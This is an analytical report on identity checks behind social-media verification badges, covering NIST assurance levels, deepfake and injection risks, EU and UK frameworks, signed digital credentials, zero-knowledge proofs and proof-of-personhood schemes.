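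NIST's limit on accepting fraudulent documents is a thousand times higher than its limit on false matches, and attackers can exploit the gap. Suppose a forger puts his own portrait on a driving licence but uses a real person's name, birth date and licence number. The details match official records and his face matches the portrait, so only examining the document could reveal the forgery. A system that meets NIST's limit could accept one such forgery in ten.

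If the provider relied on that licence alone, as IAL1 allows, the forger would then pass. At IAL2 he would also have to show that he controlled a second item, such as the victim's phone account. At either level, the provider could expose him by comparing his face with the photograph in the licensing authority's records, if it had access to them. Checking a chip's digital signature would also defeat a printed forgery, and the 10% allowance does not apply to such cryptographic checks.

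An invented name is less likely to succeed because the records should contain no such person. Even at IAL1, checking the applicant's details against those records is probably more useful for stopping invented identities than examining the picture of the document. The exception is a criminal who has spent time building up false records for the invented person.

At least two of the commercial document checkers in the DHS tests would fail to meet these limits, one of them on both measures. Social networks don't have to follow the guidelines, but providers that do must have independent bodies test their biometric software periodically, and must publish the results of both biometric and document tests.

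### Rules against injected and forged media

None of those limits covers a deepfake that an attacker injects into the video feed, bypassing the camera. NIST covers injection in a separate part of the guidelines, new in this edition, that sets no maximum error rate. NIST warns there that all types of remote identity proofing, including live video calls with a human agent, "are in some way vulnerable". Temoshok and colleagues think liveness checks and live document capture make injection harder, but don't consider them sufficient against every attack.

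In NIST's wording, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the requirements, a provider that uses remote capture must:

- use technical controls to gain confidence that a real camera produced the pictures, for example by detecting virtual cameras or modified phones;
- analyse everything the applicant submits for signs of forgery or tampering;
- test its automated analysis on available fakes and on genuine media, and document which fakes it used and how many it missed;
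- exchange data only over authenticated, protected channels.

If an agent attends by video, the provider must also train the agent to recognise signs of manipulation and make random requests of the applicant, such as asking them to move an object in front of their face.

NIST recommends that providers add a passive check for forged media to every capture, look for the signatures of known AI generators, and have people review the software's decisions. It also advises them to authenticate the camera or use device attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence of the device's state.

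NIST recommends attestation, in which a device proves that it is genuine, but does not require it. This matters because software that looks for known virtual cameras may miss a new one. NIST does not explain its choice, but a strict requirement would probably exclude many honest people with old phones or ordinary webcams. A platform could accept such devices for a basic badge and require their owners to pass an attended check for a stronger one.

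Providers must test their software on "available" fakes, but detectors often do much worse on material from unfamiliar generators. A low error rate on last year's fakes could therefore overstate how well the software detects new ones. Providers must publish their results for face comparison but not for these tests, although relying parties can ask for the figures.

NIST's example of a random request may also need revision, because covering part of the face helped one face-swapping program evade detection in the Brno experiment. A trained agent might still notice a hand that appears to pass behind the cheek, but providers should test each request against current tools before relying on it.

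### Ten attempts against a 7% check

A check that stops more than 93% of presentation attacks gives less protection if an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. In general, with a success rate of *p* and *n* attempts, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. If 7% of a laboratory's masks always fool the system and the rest never do, an attacker who shows the same mask ten times still has only a 7% chance of success. But if he changes the lighting, improves the mask or finds a clearer photograph of his victim between attempts, his tenth may be much more likely to succeed than his first. He can also target victims whose faces he copies well.

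The 52% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly a small risk grows. It also does not account for injection, since a product that accepted half of all injected videos could still meet the 7% limit.

Limiting the number of attempts greatly reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, allowing three attempts instead of ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 52% to about 20%. Using a better product has a similar effect. The best passive system in the DHS tests accepted 1.7% of attacks, so ten attempts would have about a 16% chance of at least one success. Three attempts against that system would have about a 5% chance.

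NIST appears to set no maximum number of selfie attempts in its rules for biometrics or for the individual levels. It does require providers to defend against automated attacks, and recommends that they recognise returning devices and watch for unusual bursts of activity. Entrust, which sells identity checks, advises providers to limit retries and to stop applicants from uploading files in place of live capture. Entrust has a commercial interest, but there is good reason to limit retries, because each one gives an impostor another chance to pass.

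A limit of three attempts per account achieves little if the attacker can open another account, so the platform should also count attempts per device and per document number. These limits work better against someone impersonating a real person than against someone inventing a persona. An attacker who impersonates Pratt has to use Pratt's passport number each time, whereas someone who invents faces for a selfie-only badge can start each attempt with a new face and no document.

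Limits on attempts also affect honest users. A system that wrongly rejects 5.4% of genuine people in dim light would reject only about one in 6,000 three times in a row if their attempts were independent. In practice the number would be higher, because people who fail in a dark room often try again there. Platforms should therefore send people who reach the limit to a trained human instead of rejecting them outright. NIST recommends this for people whom automated checks fail.

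### How laboratories test liveness and injection detection

NIST requires tests of liveness checks to follow the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, which sets out how a laboratory should show false faces to a system's camera and report how many it accepts. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, but NIST does, limiting the share of fakes accepted to 7%. If a vendor says only that its product "conforms" to the standard, a buyer still needs to ask what types of fake the laboratory used and how many the product accepted.

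NIST names no equivalent standard for injection attacks. The European standards body CEN approved a specification, CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024. It is for provisional application and initially valid for three years, according to CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). The Swedish standards institute, SIS, lists a version it approved in February 2026.

According to the Swedish listing, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the specification explains how to plan an evaluation in which a laboratory injects false biometric data and checks whether the product detects it. The laboratory also tests whether the product still accepts genuine users, since a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone. The evaluation excludes masks and photographs shown to the camera, because the ISO standard covers those.

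The specification also does not cover the cryptographic mechanisms that may protect the device, such as secure chips. A buyer who relies on attestation for defence therefore needs separate evidence that the attestation is sound.

The number of products that have passed CEN/TS 18099 is hard to establish, because companies tend to announce their own successes and there seems to be no public register that covers every laboratory. Even a complete count could mislead, because the specification gives guidance on creating a test plan, and laboratories may differ in the number and quality of the attacks they try. Platforms should therefore ask vendors for the full test report.

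Some efforts aim to make results easier to compare. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, certifies face-verification products for accuracy, bias and liveness, including deepfake detection. The UK is preparing a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors, according to Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*. If either published results by product and type of attack, platforms could rely much less on vendors' announcements.

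### The European Union's levels

The EU's electronic identity regulation, eIDAS, sets three assurance levels: low, substantial and high. The low level offers limited confidence in a claimed identity and is meant to reduce the risk of misuse. The substantial level is meant to reduce that risk substantially, and the high level is meant to prevent misuse.

The European levels are not equivalent to IAL1, IAL2 and IAL3 because the two systems grade different things. An IAL describes only how well a provider established who somebody was at enrolment, and NIST grades the strength of later logins on a separate scale. A European level applies to the electronic identity as a whole, including how the holder logs in with it. If a person passed an excellent identity check but then received only a password, they would have a high level for proofing and a low one for authentication in NIST's system, whereas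 in the EU the weak login would lower the single grade.

Unlike NIST's levels, EU law also provides for electronic identities for companies and the people who represent them. The European system may therefore be more useful for a badge like X's gold tick, where readers need to know whether the company is responsible for the account.

### The UK's GPG 45

The UK government's Good Practice Guide 45 (GPG 45), *How to prove and verify someone's identity* (November 2024 edition), defines four levels of confidence: low, medium, high and very high. It mostly describes attacks by how close the impostor is to the victim, whereas NIST describes them by scale and sophistication.

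Identity checks at the low confidence level reduce the risk from invented identities and from impostors with no relationship to the person they claim to be. Medium-confidence checks also cover impostors with private information about the victim, such as an employee in the victim's personnel department. High-confidence checks also cover impostors who are friends or relatives of the victim, and those who don't match the victim's photograph. Very-high-confidence checks also cover impostors who try to look like the victim, for example with a mask or make-up.

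To reach a level, a provider scores five things: how strong the evidence is, whether it is genuine, whether the identity has existed over time, whether the identity is at high risk of fraud, and whether it belongs to the applicant. The scores must meet one of the permitted combinations, called identity profiles, rather than a total, so an excellent passport can't compensate for failing to check who is holding it. The *UK digital verification services trust framework (1.0) pre-release* (2026), the rules under which identity services can get certified, lists 32 profiles across the four levels. According to *Identity profiles*, some leave out the history or fraud check, usually because another part of the process already covers that risk.

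No single British level corresponds to the American IAL2. If Pratt's acquaintance lived with him, he might manage to enrol in Pratt's name at IAL2 by intercepting a posted code, a danger that NIST acknowledges. Britain's high level is meant to guard against this kind of impostor, so an IAL2 check by post may be closer to the UK's medium level, while one with a face comparison and a good liveness check has some of the protections of high or even very high.

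The two countries also rank evidence differently. Under GPG 45, a bank current account scores 3 out of 4 for strength, the same as a British photocard driving licence. Under NIST's rules, a bank account with no facial image or other biometric can't be strong evidence, so it would normally count as fair.

European identity levels also match UK ones only loosely. GPG 45 gives an officially notified EU identity a strength of 2 at the substantial level and 3 at the high level. These scores apply to a single piece of evidence, so someone with a "high" European identity does not automatically reach "high" confidence in the UK. The provider still has to complete the rest of an identity profile.

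A new edition, *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026), applies when the new trust framework takes effect. The government published the final framework on 9 June 2026 and expected it to take effect on 1 September (*Final release of the 1.0 trust framework*, 2026). The framework's rules now focus on individuals, but a provider may also confirm facts about a person's relationship to an organisation, such as their authority to act for it.

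Certified services can display a new mark, UK CertifID. The mark certifies the service that performs identity checks, not the people who pass them or what they post. If a social network showed it near a user's name, readers could make the familiar mistake of thinking it applies to the user or their posts.

### What each level would have stopped

The table below applies NIST's levels to the ways badges fail. The ratings are inferences from the rules, not measured fraud rates, and they assume that the provider follows the rules.

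| Failure | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant invents a person who appears in no records | Good protection | Good | Good |
| The applicant uses a real person's stolen details or document | Some | Good | Very good |
| The applicant adds a generated video of the document's owner | Little or none from the face check, if there is one | Some, depending on the method | Very good |
| A company's name appears on an account it did not approve | None | None | None |
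| One person runs several verified accounts | Some, if the provider links them | Some | Some |
| Someone else later takes over the account | None | None | None, unless the platform checks again |
| A correctly identified controller displays somebody else's face | None | None | None |

The levels help most clearly by stopping false enrolments. Under IAL1, a fraudster can't enrol with a generated face alone, because the provider also needs evidence and matching records. IAL2 makes stolen documents harder to use, and IAL3 removes the easiest opportunity for injection because the applicant doesn't control the camera. Even at IAL3, a corrupt agent could approve a false applicant, which is why NIST requires controls against collusion. A fraudster could also pay someone to enrol honestly and hand over the result.

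The impostor who bought a tick for a false Eli Lilly account could have passed at any level as himself. Twitter would then have known who he was, which might have deterred him, but it would not have known that he didn't work for Eli Lilly. *Organisation Identity*, an older guide from CESG, the British government's former information-security authority, says the checker should identify the individual and separately confirm that the organisation has authorised that person to act for it. The impostor would have failed that second check.

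Higher levels don't automatically prevent one person from running several accounts either. Pratt's passport number would link his four accounts, but passport numbers wouldn't link the accounts of somebody who enrolled under several false identities. To catch such a person, a provider can compare each new applicant's face with all those already enrolled, but this search is optional at every level. NIST allows false alarms in up to one in 1,000 searches, which could mean 1,000 false alarms among a million new applicants. A person must review each apparent match before the provider refuses anyone.

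The levels offer limited help after enrolment. Providers must have a policy on when to verify users again, and must validate changes to core attributes. At IAL3 they also have a biometric sample to check against when someone tries to recover an account, which might have helped in the Instagram takeovers of 2026. But a later remote check is still weaker than the original in-person one, because an attacker could try to inject a fake from their own phone.

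The most important limit for synthetic personas is that no level governs the face an account later displays. Even IAL3 would probably not have stopped the creator of @jessicaa.foster, and it would not stop Pratt. He could visit an office, let an agent compare his face with his passport, give a fingerprint and leave with a security key. Nothing in the NIST levels would prevent him from then using that key to log in as Ida Kroll. The platform would need its own rule about profile pictures to stop him from displaying her face under a badge that implies it is his.

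## Can signed digital credentials replace pictures of faces and documents?

Remote identity checks are vulnerable to generated media because a provider has to judge from pictures whether a document and a face are real. With a signed digital credential, the provider can check a signature instead. The issuer, such as a licensing authority, signs the holder's details with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the issuer publishes. If a forger changes a single letter of the name, the check fails. Even someone who uses an image generator to make a flawless picture of a driving licence can't produce a valid signature without the authority's private key.

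### Passport chips

Most countries now issue passports with a chip that holds the printed details, the portrait and a signature from the issuing state. Many phones can read the chip when the applicant holds the passport against them. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the name or the portrait since the passport office signed them.

A signature doesn't prevent copying, however. Someone who has read Colin Pratt's chip could write the same data, signature included, to a blank one. Many chips therefore also hold a private key that they never release. The reader sends a random number, and the chip has to use the key to compute its reply. A copy can't do this because it doesn't have the key. Some older passports lack this protection.

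Reading a passport's chip is far more reliable than examining a photograph of the page, a task that most document checkers failed in the US government's tests. But the chip doesn't show who is holding the passport, so the platform still has to compare faces and rule out generated video. The signed portrait at least gives the platform a reference picture that the applicant can't change.

### A mobile driving licence, step by step

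A mobile driving licence ties the credential to the holder's phone. The international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5, published in 2021, specifies how a phone presents the licence in person, and the later ISO/IEC TS 18013-7 extends this to websites and apps. Suppose Pratt has such a licence and a platform asks for it before granting a badge.

1. The licensing authority confirms who Pratt is. His phone generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the authority. The authority calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for each item in the licence. It then signs a document containing all the hashes, the phone's public key and an expiry date.
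2. The phone keeps its private key in secure hardware, which can use the key but is built never to release it.
3. The platform sends a request that lists the items it wants, such as the name and portrait, and includes a fresh random number.
4. The phone displays the request, and Pratt approves it with his fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The phone sends the requested items, the authority's signed document and a signature of its own that covers the random number. The platform checks the authority's signature, recalculates the hashes of the items it received, and checks the phone's signature against the public key in the document.
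6. The platform checks that the licence is still valid. The authority may publish a list of revoked licences, or it may issue credentials that last only a few weeks and stop renewing those it has withdrawn.

The random number in the third step makes a recording of an earlier presentation useless, because the phone has to sign a new number each time.

The European Union's wallets follow much the same sequence, with some added legal protections. Under the EU's 2024 regulation, a company that wants to rely on a wallet must register, declare which data it will request and identify itself to the user. It may not request any other data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024) also requires a wallet to authenticate its user before it performs any other function. For secure hardware, the EU suggests chips built into the phone, embedded SIMs or external smartcards. It also wants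 member states to agree on a plan for access to the built-in chips, since a government can't assume that its app can use them on every phone.

### What forgers lose and what they can still do

| Attack | Effect on a signed credential |
|---|---|
| A generated or edited picture of a licence | None, because a picture carries no valid signature |
| A changed name or portrait in a genuine credential | None, because the hash no longer matches |
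| A copy of the credential on another phone | None while the private key stays in the first phone |
| A stolen phone | The thief also needs the PIN or a way past the fingerprint or face check |
| A lent phone, or a holder under threat | Succeeds, because the phone and signature are genuine |
| A false identity at the issuing stage | Succeeds, because the issuer signs it |
| A stolen issuer key | Succeeds for any name and portrait until relying parties stop trusting the key |

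Generated faces probably pose their most important remaining risk when credentials are issued. If an authority puts licences on phones after a remote selfie check, a fraudster can try to pass that check with a face swap. If he succeeds, he gets a credential that every relying party accepts. EU wallets must meet the highest of the EU's three assurance levels, but a user can start with an identity at the middle level and make up the difference through additional remote steps. Those steps may include the kind of check that face swaps are designed to beat.

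Having one issuer check the face carefully is still better than having hundreds of platforms check it badly. The issuer often has an official portrait on file and can call applicants whose identity is in doubt into an office. But a mistake by the issuer does more harm, so a relying party should know how each issuer enrols people before trusting its credentials.

A lent phone is harder to deal with. The fourth step shows that somebody who could unlock the phone approved the request. That is normally Pratt, but it could be his acquaintance if Pratt shares the PIN. Comparing a new selfie with the signed portrait would bring back the risk of injected video, so accepting the risk of lending may be reasonable for an ordinary badge.

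Cryptography cannot detect coercion, because a signature that Pratt approves under threat is identical to one he approves freely. A platform can only make coerced presentations less valuable, for instance by notifying him afterwards through another channel and letting him withdraw the badge.

Someone who stole an issuer's signing key could create a valid licence for Ida Kroll, with her generated face as the official portrait. Relying parties would have to stop trusting the key, and honest people whose licences depended on it would need new ones. The regulation requires a member state to suspend its wallet without undue delay if a breach affects the wallet's reliability, and to withdraw it if the problem lasts for three months. In 2017 Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards after researchers discovered that attackers could work out the cards' private keys.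 The flaw was in the chips, not the issuer's key, but the case shows roughly how disruptive such a repair can be.

### The EU wallet in December 2026

The European Digital Identity (EUDI) Wallet is a legal and technical standard for apps that store signed identity data and other credentials. Every EU member state must offer at least one such app by 24 December 2026. In early December, three states appear to have an app in public use, and probably none has a complete wallet with EU certification.

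The three countries with a wallet in production are Denmark, France and Italy. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker last updated on 26 October, lists three wallets in production and eight in public pilots across 37 countries, ten of them outside the EU. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) also reported that three states had delivered wallets by September. None of the three apps had yet been formally notified to the EU. The tracker's page on *Denmark* adds that the Danish app, AltID, can verify age and identity but lacks the wallet's full functions. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *eIDAS2 and the digital identity wallet* confirms that Denmark is adding functions in stages.

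Romania may be a fourth. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported that it had launched a wallet, but the tracker's latest entry for the country, from August, still lists a closed pilot. Germany's wallet is due to launch with around 40 partners on 2 January 2027, just after the deadline (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'*).

Certification is further behind than the apps. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said that no wallet had been "deployed or certified" in early 2026, as quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. ENISA opened a consultation on a draft certification scheme only in April, according to Interoperable Europe. On 2 December a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission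 was still working on certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). He speaks for one government, but the tracker and ENISA's timetable support his account.

The regulation requires very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to accept the wallet where users must log in. The European Commission's list of 6 November 2026 contains 25 such platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube. The Commission added Reddit and Roblox in August. It added ChatGPT at the same time, but as a search engine, which the wallet rule does not cover. Bluesky is not on the list.

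The regulation sets no separate start date for these platforms. Baker McKenzie's *European Union EUDI Wallet harmonizes identification and age gating* (2026) says the common interpretation is that their duty to accept wallets begins when member states provide the first ones. If no wallet yet meets all the requirements, the platforms may not have to accept any. Banks, telecoms companies and other private services that must use strong authentication have until December 2027 to start accepting wallets.

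A platform must accept the wallet for logins only when the user asks to use it, and it may request only the data the login needs. It doesn't have to offer an identity badge or base its existing badge on the wallet. Relying parties must not refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires identification, so Pratt could log in with a wallet and still call himself Ida Kroll. A platform could presumably accept that login but decline to give him an identity badge.

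epicenter.works (2026), a digital rights organisation, objects that draft technical rules would let platforms meet their duty with passkeys. A passkey is a cryptographic key for logging in. It would help a platform recognise a returning user, and so support continuity, but it doesn't carry a signed name or portrait. If the objection is right, Instagram could comply with the law without learning anything new about who controls its badged accounts.

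### Selective disclosure

Suppose the platform needs to know only that the controller holds a valid government credential and that the displayed name matches it. A paper or plastic licence would also reveal Pratt's birth date and licence number, which the platform does not need.

With selective disclosure, the phone sends only the items the user approves. The authority signed a list of hashes rather than the details themselves, so the phone can send the name in readable form and leave the rest as hashes. The platform hashes "Colin Pratt" and finds the result on the signed list, which confirms that the authority vouched for the name.

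A plain hash would hide a birth date badly. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so a platform could calculate the hash of each and see which one appears on the list. The authority prevents this by combining each item with its own long random number, called a salt, before hashing it. The phone reveals the salt only for the items it discloses.

In this example, Pratt can't get a badge for an account named "Ida Kroll", because his licence carries a different name. But he could rename the account "Colin Pratt", leave Ida's picture in place and pass. To test likeness, the platform would also have to ask for the signed portrait and compare it with the profile picture. Pratt would fail that comparison, and generating a selfie wouldn't help because the check doesn't use one. The signed portrait is perhaps the most useful thing a signed credential could offer against invented personas, because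 the state rather than the applicant chooses the reference picture.

That benefit comes with a loss of privacy. According to epicenter.works, draft EU rules would add a mandatory facial image to the wallet's minimum identity data, so users would hand over their portrait whenever they identified themselves. The organisation is right that most services don't need it. Badges that include a claim about someone's face are among the few uses that need a portrait, and an optional one would work equally well.

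### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Even with selective disclosure, companies can link different uses of the same credential. Each time Pratt uses it, his phone sends the same authority signature, hashes and public key. Two companies could compare records and tell that they had seen the same licence, even if neither had asked for his name. Authorities can reduce this risk by giving each phone a batch of single-use copies with different salts and keys. But an authority could recognise its own signatures, so it could still identify the user if a company shared its records.

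A zero-knowledge proof lets a user show the platform that a statement is true without sending those values or revealing anything else. One of the simplest examples is a method that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989 for proving that someone knows a secret number.

Let *x* be the secret, and let *g* and *y* = *gˣ* be public. The calculation uses a number system in which raising *g* to a power is easy but, as far as anyone knows, finding *x* from *y* is impractical for today's computers.

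1. The phone chooses a random number *r* and sends *t* = *gʳ*.
2. The platform replies with a random challenge, *c*.
3. The phone sends *s* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The platform checks that *gˢ* = *t* × *yᶜ*.

A phone that holds the secret *x* always passes, because *gˢ* is *gʳ* multiplied by *gˣ* raised to the power *c*. A cheat could prepare an answer if he guessed the challenge in advance, but with 2¹²⁸ possible challenges he has almost no chance of guessing correctly. To be able to answer two different challenges, *c*₁ and *c*₂, with the same *t*, he would need two answers, *s*₁ and *s*₂. From these he could calculate *x* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (*c*₁ − *c*₂), so he would have to know the secret.

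The platform doesn't learn *x*, because the random *r* masks it in *s*. Nothing else leaks either. The platform could produce an equally valid record without the phone, by picking *s* and *c* first and then calculating *t* = *gˢ* / *yᶜ*. Since it could do this without knowing *x*, the record can't give it any information about *x*. The real exchange is convincing only because the phone had to commit to *t* before it received the challenge.

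A proof about a credential applies the same principle to a longer statement. For Pratt's badge, the statement would be roughly: "I hold a credential with a valid signature from a recognised authority, its name field contains 'Colin Pratt', it has not expired, and I control its private key." Software turns each part of the ordinary check into equations. The phone commits to the hidden values, including the signature and the salts, and answers random challenges that test whether those values satisfy the equations. The phone usually derives the challenges from a hash of its commitments, so it can send the whole proof in one message.

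The platform already knows the displayed name, so it learns only that the name matches a valid credential. The licence number, the birth date and even the authority's signature stay on the phone. The platform can't tell whether the same Colin Pratt has other accounts, unless the scheme adds a nullifier, a code that reveals when the same credential is used again.

Even with this mathematics, requiring an exact name match would reject people who use a shortened first name, a professional name or a different spelling of a name from another alphabet. A platform could let the phone prove a match with any of several forms, but it would first have to decide which forms to accept.

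### What deployed systems do now

Companies and governments have mainly used zero-knowledge proofs to check age. In 2025 Google added them to Google Wallet, its app for payment cards and digital documents, so that users could show they were over a certain age without giving a birth date. That July it released the code, called Longfellow, as open source. Longfellow works with a common type of signature that authorities and phones already use. Many earlier designs would have required issuers to adopt new signatures that secure hardware in phones often did not support. Google's researchers reported in 2024 that a phone could generate a proof for a mobile licence in about 1.2 seconds, which is fast enough for someone applying for a badge.

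The European Commission has built an age check on the same specifications as the EUDI Wallet. A user has to supply detailed personal data when setting it up, but online services receive only a confirmation of age. This doesn't by itself show that each confirmation uses a zero-knowledge proof or that nobody can link two of them.

A proof that a name matches would be technically similar to a proof of age, so a platform could probably introduce one without new cryptography. It would be harder to persuade enough authorities to issue credentials and enough users to carry them.

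Even with a perfect proof, a platform can link two presentations through the user's account, internet address or device. A careless revocation check may also reveal information. If the platform has to ask the authority about Pratt's licence, the authority finds out where he is using it. If the platform looks up a numbered entry in a downloaded list instead, it gets a number it may recognise next time. Short-lived credentials avoid both problems, but the phone has to renew them often.

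The regulation prohibits technical designs that let credential issuers or anyone else track users without their permission. Where a service doesn't need to identify the user, wallets must also support techniques that make presentations unlinkable (the English text has "unlikeability", presumably a misprint), though this doesn't mean the techniques will be used every time. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn the safeguards are not ready and the wallet could make people easier to track.

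### How a company could vouch for an account

Only Fennick can confirm that Pratt speaks for it, and the platform needs a way to check that the confirmation comes from the company.

Control of a web domain, which Bluesky uses for its handles, is easy to check and works well when readers know the address. A public business register also shows that a company called Fennick legally exists, and may list its directors. But an impostor can copy Fennick's registration number from the register into an application, so the entry is useful only if the platform contacts the company using contact details that the applicant didn't supply.

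The same weakness affects the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies organisations, mainly in finance. Anyone can look up Fennick's code and copy it. A newer version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), adds signatures. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system, authorises issuers. An issuer checks the company and its representatives, then signs a credential that links the LEI to keys they control. The company can arrange further credentials for people in particular roles, including outsiders, such as Pratt, engaged for a specific task.

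Fennick could then sign a short statement: "Fennick authorises account 48213 on this platform to speak about its vitamins until 30 June 2027. Colin Pratt operates the account, and its presenter, Ida Kroll, is computer-generated." The platform would check the signature and the account number, follow the chain of credentials back to the Foundation, and confirm that the person who signed for Fennick was authorised to. The statement should use a permanent account number because a handle can change or pass to someone else. Finally, Pratt would have to accept the statement from within the account, since otherwise a company could attach its name to a stranger's account.

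The impostor who announced free insulin in Eli Lilly's name could not have produced such a statement without a key from Eli Lilly. But he could have registered a real company with a similar name and obtained a genuine LEI for it. Platforms should therefore show readers the name and country of the legal entity that signed, and still review names that resemble a famous brand.

A signed statement also lets the company end its responsibility. When Pratt's contract expires, Fennick can revoke the statement and the platform can remove the badge the same day. But if he gives his password to an acquaintance without telling Fennick, the statement stays valid and the badge becomes misleading. The platform could make this harder by requiring a fresh signature from Pratt's phone every few months.

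Europe may offer a simpler route. Under the regulation, EUDI Wallets can represent companies and the people who act for them, and users can apply electronic seals, the corporate equivalent of signatures. The European Commission has also proposed separate European Business Wallets to give companies and public bodies secure identification across borders. Either could carry Fennick's statement if platforms agreed on a format for it, though reaching that agreement may take longer than the cryptographic work.

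### Device attestation and signed capture

Some people have no digital credential, and some checks still need a live selfie. In both cases, signatures can help by giving the platform evidence about the device that took the picture.

In device attestation, a phone's secure hardware signs a report about the phone's state. The manufacturer places the signing key in the hardware and vouches for it with a certificate. When the platform sends a random number, the phone includes it in the report, which may also cover the phone's model, whether its operating system is unmodified, and which app made the request. Apple and Google both offer such services to app developers. EUDI Wallets use a related method. Under the European Commission's rules, the wallet's provider must sign an attestation for each copy of the wallet in use, so that others can recognise a genuine copy.

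Attestation protects well, but not completely, against injection from a modified or simulated phone. An attacker may extract a key from a badly protected phone model or find a flaw that the attestation report doesn't cover. Most ordinary webcams can't provide attestation.

Signed capture lets a platform detect changes made to a picture after the camera has taken it. The camera or its app calculates a hash of the image and signs it, often along with the time. Several camera makers store these records in a shared format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The protection depends on the camera signing only what it has captured. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got a Z6III camera to sign an image from elsewhere.

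Neither method shows that the scene in front of the lens is real. Pratt can play a video of Ida Kroll on a good monitor and point an unmodified phone at it. The phone's report will be accurate and the signature valid, because a real camera did record the monitor at that moment.

Attestation is still useful because it forces the attacker to put the fake in front of the camera, where a liveness check can look for physical traces. A phone with a depth sensor can also measure whether the face is flat and sign that measurement along with the picture. The US government's liveness tests covered only fakes shown to a camera, so their results apply better to a system that requires attestation than to one that accepts video from any source.

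## What do proof-of-personhood schemes prove, and how can they be cheated?

Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to show a platform that Colin Pratt is one human being with one account, without revealing who he is. A signed licence can prove his name, but the platform may not need to know it. The schemes would let him keep the name "Ida Kroll" on one account while stopping him from opening three more for other clients.

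### One credential per person, and no trail

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements. First, an issuer must give each person at most one credential and take steps against theft and transfer, for instance by making credentials expire. Second, the holder must be able to use a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms or trace them to the holder, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

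According to Adler and colleagues, AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. The issuer doesn't have to meet applicants itself. It could accept a passport, because the holder had to go through in-person steps to get it.

Adler and colleagues favour several issuers over one, so that no single body controls who can take part. The limit is therefore one credential per person from each issuer. If a platform accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, Pratt could open three accounts, though not a thousand.

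Adler and two of the co-authors worked at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, the largest scheme of this kind. The paper states that it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

### Enrolment, proof and nullifier

Suppose Pratt enrols with an issuer and then wants accounts on two platforms, Plaza and Harbour. In outline, a scheme of the kind Adler and colleagues describe could work like this:

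1. The issuer checks that Pratt hasn't enrolled before, for example by looking for his passport number on a list of numbers already used. His phone creates a secret key, *s*, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. It records that somebody has used the passport number, but not which key went with it.
2. When Pratt opens an account on Plaza, his phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the secret behind one of the keys on the list. Plaza doesn't learn which one.
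3. The phone also calculates a nullifier, *N* = *H*(*s*, "Plaza"), where *H* is a hash function. The proof covers this calculation, so Pratt can't send an invented code. Plaza stores the nullifier.
4. If Pratt tries to open a second account on Plaza, his phone produces the same nullifier, and Plaza refuses him.
5. On Harbour, the phone calculates *H*(*s*, "Harbour"), which is a completely different code. Harbour accepts him as new. If the two platforms compare records, they find two codes with no visible connection.

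The issuer can't trace him either, because it never sees *s* and so can't calculate his nullifiers. If Plaza bans him for fraud, it blocks his code without learning his name. Plaza could also allow each person three accounts by including a number from 1 to 3 in the calculation. Each number would give a separate code, so nobody could tell that the three accounts had the same owner.

The proof hides only the credential, so Pratt would still give himself away by using the same generated face on both platforms.

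*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts. It does this with an "ideal functionality", a tool cryptographers often use to define security. This is an imaginary trusted party that does exactly what the scheme should do and reveals nothing else. A real protocol is secure if attackers can achieve no more against it than they could against the imaginary party. The paper also gives efficient constructions that meet the definitions.

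It also adds a second kind of credential, which one person issues to another to record reputation or a real-world dealing. Pratt's clients could each give him one. A credential that somebody bought yesterday would have no such history, so a platform might reasonably trust it less. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration that uses the same two kinds of credential, with companies, universities or communities as issuers. Each issuer confirms only that a person is unique among its own members, so someone who belongs to five communities could hold five credentials.

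The definitions assume that the issuer is honest and competent. If the issuer enrols Pratt twice by mistake, he can pass as two people using mathematically valid proofs.

### Four ways to tell whether somebody is new

Issuers have four main ways to find out whether an applicant has enrolled before.

| Method | What limits each person | Main ways to cheat | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | The state gives each person one official identity | A second official identity; a wallet that allows several pseudonyms | EU version proposed, not running |
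| Biometrics (World ID) | The issuer compares each newcomer's irises with everyone else's | Disguise; paying others to enrol | About 18 million |
| Vouching (BrightID, Proof of Humanity) | Existing members confirm the newcomer | Separate social circles; collusion; generated video | Proof of Humanity: about 17,000 in 2022; BrightID: unclear |
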